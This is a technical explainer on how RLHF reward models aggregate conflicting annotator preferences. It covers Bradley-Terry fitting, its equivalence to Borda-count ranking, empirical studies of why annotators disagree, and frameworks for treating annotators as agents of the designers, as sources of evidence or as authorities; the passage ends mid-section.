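# Handling annotator disagreement in preference-based AI training: explicit aggregation rules and implicit averaging

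## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of internet text, not to answer questions helpfully or safely. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can fully write down what a good answer contains. Developers collect many such picks, fit a scoring function to them, and train the model to write answers that score well. Researchers first built the technique for simulated robots and Atari games. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), much of RLHF's vocabulary for language models goes back to the 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

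The annotators who make the comparisons often disagree with one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They considered that quite high, but two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the data still contained a good deal of conflict. In the standard pipeline, nobody decides how to handle that conflict. The pipeline fits a statistical model to the conflicting labels, and the model gives each response a single score.

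### The standard pipeline

The developer starts with a base model, usually a pretrained model that it has already fine-tuned on answers written by people. It gathers prompts and samples several responses to each. Annotators either pick the better of two responses or rank a longer list, which the developer splits into pairs. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise labels. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

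Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

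log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

and the training procedure minimises the total over all labels. If the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, that label adds about 0.13 to the loss; if the network has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the label adds about 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences count. Adding five points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

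The last stage trains the language model against these scores. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. The penalty is there because the reward model is only trustworthy on text similar to what annotators actually compared, and because a policy without it can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. If training reached the exact optimum, each response would end up with probability proportional to

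base probability × exp(β × reward)

so β sets how strongly the reward pulls the policy away from its starting point. Take two responses that the base model considers equally likely, with rewards 0.4 apart. At β = 1 the better-scored one becomes about one and a half times as likely as the other. At β = 10 it becomes about 55 times as likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey from which this notation comes, point out that errors which look minor in the reward model can for this reason become large ones in the finished policy.

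Some developers skip the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula above to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, then put the result into the BT loss so that the language model trains on the labels directly. (Their β multiplies the penalty, so it is the inverse of the β used here.) Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler to run, but it does not resolve the disagreement between annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and offers no theory of whose preferences count.

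Learned reward models are still in use, and a team can train a policy with one without collecting any labels itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes its rewards from a publicly available reward model and uses only the prompts from a well-known human preference dataset. A team that does this inherits whatever treatment of annotator disagreement went into that reward model.

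### One prompt, three responses

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job to start a business. Response A gives a direct recommendation. Response B sets out the considerations on each side and leaves the decision to the user. Response C does the same as B, but less clearly and at greater length.

Sixty per cent of annotators want an answer to the question, and rank A over B over C. The other forty per cent think a chatbot has no business steering a stranger's career. They rank B over C over A, since even the muddled version is better in their eyes than a recommendation. The pairwise win rate P(A over B) is the share of annotators who prefer A to B, and these two rankings fix all of the win rates:

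| Share who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – |

No set of BT scores reproduces this table. For P(A over B) and P(A over C) both to equal 0.6, A must score about 0.41 above each of B and C, because 0.41 is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. But then B and C have the same score, and the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred to the other, even though every annotator ranks them the same way. Separating their scores to fix that prediction makes at least one of the other two wrong. The final order of the three responses depends on which predictions the fitted model gets wrong.

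### Why one score is a collective decision

Developers usually think of reward modelling as measurement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions behind that view: each annotator has a preference, the labelling task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators differ. This view is reasonable for many tasks. If two people disagree about whether a piece of code runs, one of them has probably made a mistake, and more labels will outweigh it.

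A 60–40 split can arise because every annotator is unsure and chooses A six times out of ten, or because six in ten annotators always choose A and the rest never do. The BT model describes the first case, but the career question is an example of the second. A developer cannot tell the two cases apart from pooled labels on A and B alone, and collecting only one label per comparison makes it harder still. Ouyang and colleagues did that for most of their data to save money, and noted that repeated labels could have shown where their contractors disagreed.

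When annotators fall into two settled camps, there is no shared score. Any ranking the developer trains on will overrule some of them, so choosing one is a decision on behalf of the group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute this difficulty to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In their hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Well-off users gain a little, while poorer ones lose information they needed to see how they could afford college. The labels reflect that the poorer students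 were in the minority but not how much more they had at stake.

The default is implicit averaging, which means pooling all labels and fitting one reward to them, so minimising the training loss settles any conflicts between labels. Each label counts as a vote and doesn't record strength of preference, so an annotator who finds A marginally worse than B contributes the same label as one who finds A dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the resulting reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. A developer who shows annotators some kinds of response more often than others also changes what goes into the average.

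An explicit aggregation rule, by contrast, is a stated procedure for turning conflicting judgments into a training target, chosen for stated reasons. Rejecting any response that at least a fifth of annotators object to on safety grounds is such a rule, and so is following the majority, if the developer can explain why. A stated rule can still be a poor one, and a developer might deliberately choose implicit averaging after considering it. But stating the rule lets other people see the choice and argue with it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems already make such collective choices without this scrutiny. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, which is why the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* treats the selection of a rule as a value judgment in itself.

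### Where a developer can intervene

Fitting the reward is only one stage at which disagreement gets settled. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) is a position paper about which people should provide input, what type of feedback they should give, and how developers should combine and use it. A developer can address disagreement at five points in the pipeline.

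- The question asked. Written instructions determine what "better" means, and so how much annotators will differ. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, then told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For a harmful request, those two instructions can favour opposite responses.
- The labels. The developer can choose who annotates, collect several labels for each comparison, or merge them before training. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent pipelines merge by majority vote, in which case a 60–40 split enters training looking exactly like a unanimous one.
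- The reward. A developer can change the loss, replace the fit with a voting rule, or keep more than one score for each response.
- The policy. Here the setting of β matters, and so does the prior decision to use scores at all, since some methods train the policy on pairwise preferences without them.
- Deployment. Different groups can have different models, or one model that adapts to the group it serves. Ouyang and colleagues raised this possibility and added a caution: a model built for one group may still affect everybody else.

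Decisions early in the list limit the later ones. If the developer stores labels without recording who gave them, nobody can later tell from the data that the forty per cent who put B first also put A last. The developer then cannot weight that group differently, or give it a score of its own, without collecting new data.

### How this differs from an election

This process resembles voting, with annotators as voters, responses as candidates and labels as ballots. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is therefore very useful here. However, its results need to be adapted, for two reasons.

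*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees a small fraction of them, and there is no guarantee about which annotators judge which responses. The output also differs, because a reward model has to generalise so that it can score any response, including ones no annotator has seen.

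The function must also generalise to people who never labelled anything. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their annotators into five groups, training reward models on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels the models had trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one team of contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the test is weak evidence about a wider public. Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on this kind of generalisation and have neglected the separate problem of combining preferences that really conflict.

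The other difference is that an election ends with a winner, while a reward model is an intermediate product. Users see only what the policy writes, and Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with attractive properties need not produce a policy that shares them. The closed-form expression shows how far the policy can depart from the reward model's ranking. Suppose only two responses are possible, one has a reward 2 points higher than the other, and the base model would give that one once in a thousand times. At β = 1, the trained policy still gives it less than 1% of the time. At β = 5, it gives it about 96% of the time, although the annotators, labels and ranking are the same.

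## Finding out why annotators disagree and what their judgments are for

Suppose annotators split 60–40 on three different prompts. On the first, the two responses give different maximum doses of a painkiller. On the second, both responses are correct, but one is twice as long as the other. On the third, the career question, A recommends a course of action and B leaves the decision to the user. A reward model fitted to any one of these pairs would learn the same gap between the scores, but a sensible developer would treat the prompts differently. They would look up the dose, perhaps let users choose the length, and think hard about who should decide how freely a chatbot gives advice on people's lives.

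A developer can't tell from the labels alone which kind of case they have. The developer also needs to know why the annotators disagreed and what the annotators were asked to do. A company that hires people to apply its own policy can reasonably overrule the forty per cent, but a company that has invited people to speak for the public needs a further argument to do so.

### What annotators disagree about

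*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on why annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose labels had previously been public only in merged form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, either calling a tie or marking one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

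A pair counted as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better than the other. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, so developers who downloaded it saw less conflict than the annotators had expressed.

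The researchers also reported a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a common measure of how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Chance here means that annotators keep their overall mix of labels but assign them at random. The weighting squares the distance between two labels, so a pair of opposite, significant preferences counts for much more than a slight preference against a tie. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so weighted disagreement was 73% and 61%, respectively, of what random labelling would produce. About 1,000 US-based workers scored HelpSteer2's responses one at a time, while 189 people recruited through the platform Prolific compared MultiPref's responses directly, so HelpSteer2's higher kappa doesn't show that its annotators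 were more like-minded.

To find out what lay behind the conflicts, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
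| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair of responses can have several causes of disagreement. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, and differences in style are far more common than mistakes. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53. Another prompt, which was underspecified, told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are fair readings of the request.

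Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and perspectives rather than annotator error. This matters because reward models, including those trained on merged labels, favour one response about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. The percentages for each cause are rough, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the responses. When three of them independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement reached kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58. They still attribute 24% of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs to error, so a developer who treated every conflict as a difference in taste would preserve many mistaken judgments.

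### Labels without a settled preference behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research to question whether many annotators' labels express a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that had little to do with each other. Such people may have no opinion and answer only because someone asked, a response known as a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever is on their minds. Still others misread the task, so their labels are measurement artefacts. Genuine preferences should be more stable when people are asked again on another day or in different words.

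Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same annotator gave to nearly identical items, and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from people in 75 countries, 20% of these comparisons (136 of 683) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, the share was 36%. They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the scores differed by at least 15 points even though the prompt, response and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive.

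These 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The sorting also depended largely on content, with trivial exchanges going into the first category and value-laden ones mostly into the second. For the career question, constructed preferences are the bigger worry. An annotator might choose A on Monday, thinking of a user who wants a straight answer, and B on Thursday, thinking of what happens if the business fails.

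Such inconsistencies did not average out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may arise because careless ratings of a prompt that most people put near 100 can hardly err upwards. Filtering also changes whose standards count, because it removes the more lenient raters along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering produces a better reward model. Their evidence supports testing labels before aggregating them more strongly than it supports discarding labels.

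### When more than one answer will do

A forced choice can also create a conflict where annotators had none. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses to prompts about local life and politics as acceptable or not. There were 107 prompts with three responses each, and three participants judged each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority acceptance, meaning that two or more of the three judges accepted them. Choosing a single winner per prompt made the first response look dominant, with 57 wins against 14 for the third. Yet the first response had majority acceptance on 79 prompts and the third on 73.

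The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80% of prompts two or more majority-supported responses. The share falls to 21.5% under a stricter test, in which all three judges had to accept at least two of the responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their acceptances meant something. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted a practical response, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The sample is too small to say how often this happens elsewhere.

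Even so, asking whether each response is acceptable can distinguish situations that produce the same labels in a forced choice. Suppose everyone in the career example finds B acceptable, but the forty per cent who prefer B find A unacceptable. A still wins the comparison by 60 to 40, but 60% of annotators accept A and 100% accept B. If instead everyone accepts both, the disagreement is a mild difference in taste, and it matters little which response the developer favours.

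### Checks that separate the cases

The cheapest informative check is to ask the same person again. Two annotators chosen at random will agree on A versus B with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, whether the annotators form two fixed camps or are all equally unsure. A second round of labels separates these possibilities. Members of fixed camps repeat their first answer every time, while the unsure annotators repeat theirs only 52% of the time. More generally, if p is the chance that a particular annotator picks A, and annotators answer afresh each time,

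agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across annotators

A gap near zero suggests that annotators are unsure, careless or indifferent, while a large gap means that they differ from one another in a stable way.

Retests have found both patterns. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they favoured the same response in 17 of 29 cases. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between those raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Because the second study collected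 similarity ratings rather than preferences, the contrast only illustrates what a retest can reveal.

Retests are very rare. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count of 56 papers reporting one among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before a retest. People may remember their answers if the gap is too short, or change their minds for good reasons if it is too long. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, which would keep the cost down.

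Annotators who pass a retest may still be answering different questions. One person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one of three mental-health experts gave 92% of AI responses a 2 for how well they kept boundaries, while another spread their ratings across 3, 4 and 5. Each expert was applying a standard, and averaging their scores yields a standard that none of them holds. A developer has to ask annotators for their reasons or interview some of them to find such differences.

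A second check is to clarify the prompt and see whether annotators disagree less. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed about 61,000 judgments by physicians on whether chatbot answers met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. So doctors could agree that an answer handled an uncertain question well, but they disagreed more when they had to guess what the patient had left out. However, these factors explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) also suggests that clarifying prompts helps modestly. Adding context to vague queries raised agreement between human evaluators by about three to five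 percentage points.

The annotators' instructions need as much attention as the prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed the task was the same. Before paying for the full dataset, a developer can test two wordings of the instructions on similar groups of annotators, using a few hundred comparisons.

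The answer options also affect how often annotators disagree. Allowing a tie, or separate "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable" answers, stops people from inventing a preference. It will usually lower exact agreement, which may alarm a team that uses agreement as its measure of quality. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but 90% of their verdicts did not contradict each other, because many mismatches involved a tie. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that finer rating scales also tend to increase variation. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports the answer options and how ties were treated.

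A retest requires an identifier for each annotator, which can be anonymous as long as it stays the same across tasks. Background information about annotators helps show whether disagreement follows language, region or experience, but collecting it requires consent and care with privacy. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing annotators who reflect the people the model will serve and publishing their individual labels. Zhang and colleagues could do their study only because someone had kept individual labels.

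Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, match annotation problems to remedies. If annotators didn't follow the instructions, the remedy is training, feedback or removal. Unclear instructions need rewriting. If an item lacks necessary information, the developer should supply it or drop the item. The developer also has to filter out unsuitable annotators, including workers who pass off a chatbot's choices as their own. Several interviewees admitted that they aimed for high agreement because reviewers expect it, although they knew that annotators can all agree and still be wrong. Harvey and colleagues also describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the instructions or the items were the more likely cause.

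For judgments that depend on personal values, they again propose improving the instructions or refining the labels. That can work when annotators interpret a word differently. But if annotators understand the question and disagree about the answer, a developer who writes instructions that make them agree is choosing the answer for them. Whether the developer may do that depends on what the annotators' judgments are for.

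### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In the first, called extension, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. A designer who thinks an annotator got a case wrong can overrule them. In the second, annotators provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to think again. In the third, they have the authority to settle the question as representatives of the public, and their decision gives the designer a reason to act even if it doesn't change the designer's mind.

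Each role needs a different pipeline. The table follows Coyne's account and puts the two kinds of evidence on separate rows because they differ on almost every point.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Agreement between annotators | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' view | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | A useful check, along with agreement with the designers' own labels | One verdict is usually enough |
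| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this correct? | A useful check, though everyone may share a mistake | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No measure of quality, since the public may be divided | Keep the percentages |
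| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | No measure of quality | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is one starting point |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants' labels matched their own, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. The 73% agreement between their annotators therefore doesn't show how often members of the public would agree. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF research in the evidence category, because the company largely let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement.

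Developers often leave the role unstated. OpenAI's general instructions told annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. Coyne thinks such gaps may partly explain low agreement. On the career question, one annotator might choose the answer they would want to read, while another chooses the one they think a cautious company would want to publish. The developer can test for this by explicitly asking one group for the first judgment and a similar group for the second. If the 60–40 split becomes 90–10 in the first group and 20–80 in the second, much of the original disagreement was about what annotators were being asked to judge.

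Coyne allows some combinations of roles. A jury's verdict, for example, may deserve respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because the state chose the jurors at random. Extension and authority can't be combined, because a developer can't select people for sharing its views and then present their choices as an independent decision by the public. Coyne warns that a company which does so may appear to shed responsibility for harm while keeping control of the outcome. Under his conditions, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. He compares this to a government setting up an independent agency. A typical annotation contract, by contrast, gives the annotators no power to stop the company from changing its mind.

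### The same split under each role

The question about the painkiller dose has a correct answer, so Coyne's framework treats the annotators' judgments as evidence of what it is. The designers have no special knowledge of pharmacology, and a representative majority can't make a dangerous dose safe. A 60–40 split on this question is a sign of trouble. If annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 will be right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a popular website has the dose wrong, the larger majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Recruiting pharmacists helps more than collecting more labels from the same people. The annotators may also be split because the prompt omits the patient's age or liver function, which can affect the maximum dose. In that case the developer should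 add the missing information or teach the model to ask for it.

Length is a matter of style, which Coyne leaves mostly to the developer. He argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and that nobody else has the standing to demand a particular tone. If the company wants short answers, it can write that into the instructions and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. But it may also want to learn what its customers like. In that case, the annotators' judgments are evidence about preferences and the 60–40 split is the finding. Reporting only the majority's choice would hide that two users in five want something else. Letting users choose causes few problems here, because one person's short answer doesn't affect anybody else's. Coyne's appeal to the developer's property rights is least convincing where style determines who can use the product, such as when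 long, elaborate answers exclude people who struggle with reading.

The career question is harder. Reasonable people continue to disagree about whether a chatbot should steer strangers' lives, and there is no agreed standard to settle it. Coyne holds that treating annotators as evidence of a correct answer is a mistake in such cases, and that either extension or authority can be appropriate. Under extension, the company decides whether its chatbot will give recommendations and is responsible for the result. Annotators' labels count as mistakes if they go against the policy, even if the moral view behind them is a good one. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it also gives a small group of employees control over advice that reaches many people.

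Under the authority approach, the company asks a representative group what the chatbot should be allowed to do and commits itself to the answer. Majority rule would favour A. Coyne notes a common defence of majority rule, which is that people who lose one vote get other chances to be in the majority. That defence is weak if the same forty per cent lose every time the chatbot has to choose between advising and holding back. Coyne says that such cases may call for giving the smaller group extra weight, but his framework has no rule for how much. A survey of public opinion could inform either approach, but finding that sixty per cent of people want a recommendation wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should give one to the rest.

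Most real prompts are less clear-cut than the three examples. People who disagree about harm often disagree about facts too, such as how likely a user is to act on the advice. An annotator may choose B because they believe most new businesses fail, then change their mind after seeing the figures. A developer who suspects this can supply the figures and run the comparison again.

### Splitting the judgment, and weighing the parts

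In most pipelines, annotators choose which response is better overall, so a single label can mix a fact, a taste and a moral view. Coyne's main recommendation is to split such judgments into separate dimensions and design a pipeline for each. Pharmacists might judge the accuracy of the medical claims, trained contractors might apply the company's style guide, and a representative panel might decide how directive the chatbot should be. He points out that even "helpfulness" combines correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Separate ratings also make disagreement easier to diagnose. If annotators agree that A is more direct and that B leaves more to the user, but disagree about which response is better, the disagreement must come from how much they value each quality.

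Separate pipelines cost more to run, and each needs its own recruitment and checks. Coyne argues that the benefits justify the cost, citing experiments in which labels for individual aspects worked better than overall labels. He accepts that there can be too many pipelines.

The parts also have to come back together. Suppose one pipeline scores A at 1 for directness and B at 0.5, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1 for respecting the user's own judgment. If directness has weight w and respect has weight 1 − w, the totals are

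A: w

B: 0.5w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.5w

and A wins only if w is greater than two thirds. Perfect data on both dimensions would not tell the developer whether w should be 0.6 or 0.7.

Coyne leaves the choice of weights open. He observes that a single overall label already contains a weighting, since each annotator applies their own, so splitting the judgment exposes an existing problem. He suggests applying the same framework to the weights, so that designers could set them, annotators could provide evidence about them, or representatives could decide them. OpenAI took the first approach with InstructGPT by telling annotators in its instructions which qualities to prioritize. Representatives would need to understand how a given weight changes the model's answers, and they could judge that only by seeing examples of answers under different weights.

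## What standard reward modelling does with disagreement

If a developer pools the labels on the career question and fits one reward to them, response B ranks first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. This result comes from the fitting method, so more labels would not change it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the other candidates. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its score is 0.6. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its score is 0.7. C scores 0.2.

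The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the 18th century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. A hundred annotators would give B 140 points, A 120 and C 40. Dividing by the 200 comparisons each response takes part in gives the same three scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which three people prefer blue to red to green and two prefer red to green to blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF would push a model towards red even though most of the group likes blue best.

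### Why the fit ranks by average win rate

The proof takes two steps. Fix one prompt and a list of n responses. Suppose the developer knows the true win rate for every pair, gives each pair the same weight, and lets each response have whatever score fits best. Write σ for the logistic function. The loss for a pair of responses y and z is then

−P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y))

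and the total loss is the sum over all pairs.

Start with what happens to the loss when the score of y rises slightly. Differentiating shows that each opponent z contributes

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)

which is the win rate that the model predicts for y against z, minus the actual one. At the minimum, no small change in r(y) can reduce the loss, so these differences must add up to zero across all of y's opponents. In other words,

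sum of predicted win rates = sum of actual win rates = (n − 1) × Borda score of y

Any single prediction can be wrong, as long as the errors for each response cancel out.

The other step is to show that the scores follow the same order as these totals. Responses don't all face the same opponents, because none of them faces itself. To even this out, give every response an imaginary contest against itself, which counts as half a win in both the predicted and the actual total. Now define

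f(t) = sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n responses z

This is the total the model predicts for a response with score t. For each response y on the list, f(r(y)) equals ½ + (n − 1) × the Borda score of y. Every term in f increases with t, so f does too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

This argument doesn't require the labels to follow the BT model. The fit reproduces every win rate if they do, but only the totals if they don't. When everyone prefers one response to all the others, no finite scores minimise the loss, because widening the gap between that response's score and the rest always lowers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds a term to f that also increases with the score, so the order stays the same.

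Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the results came from a BT model. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda voting in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought it to RLHF and showed that it applies to any hidden context, whether the conflicting labels come from different people, from one person on different days, or from two sets of instructions.

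### The fitted scores for the career question

Only differences between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to 0. The best fit then gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer B. It overstates A's chances against C by the same 18 percentage points, so A's predicted win total is correct.

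Minimising the total loss puts A and B in the wrong order because the better fit on the other two pairs outweighs the error. The unanimous preference for B over C pushes B's score up and C's down, while A's score has to stay fairly close to C's because forty per cent of annotators prefer C to A. At the best fit, the total loss across the three pairs is about 1.679. Requiring A to score at least as high as B would raise the minimum to about 1.694, a small difference but enough to determine the order.

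Developers commonly test a reward model by checking how often it picks the preferred response in new comparisons. If each pair appeared equally often, the fitted model would be right 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the ranking A, B, C. The ranking that minimises the loss is therefore worse at predicting individual choices, and a developer who looked only at the training loss would not notice.

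### How far real training departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes ample data, unconstrained scores and a fixed process for choosing which responses annotators compare. Real pipelines don't fully meet any of these assumptions.

Most datasets contain few labels per pair, so the observed win rates can be far from the population's. The number of labels also varies from pair to pair. If annotators compare A mostly with strong responses and B mostly with weak ones, B can win more often even if people like it no better than A. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an early proof that reward modelling can contradict consistent majorities relied on such uneven comparison counts.

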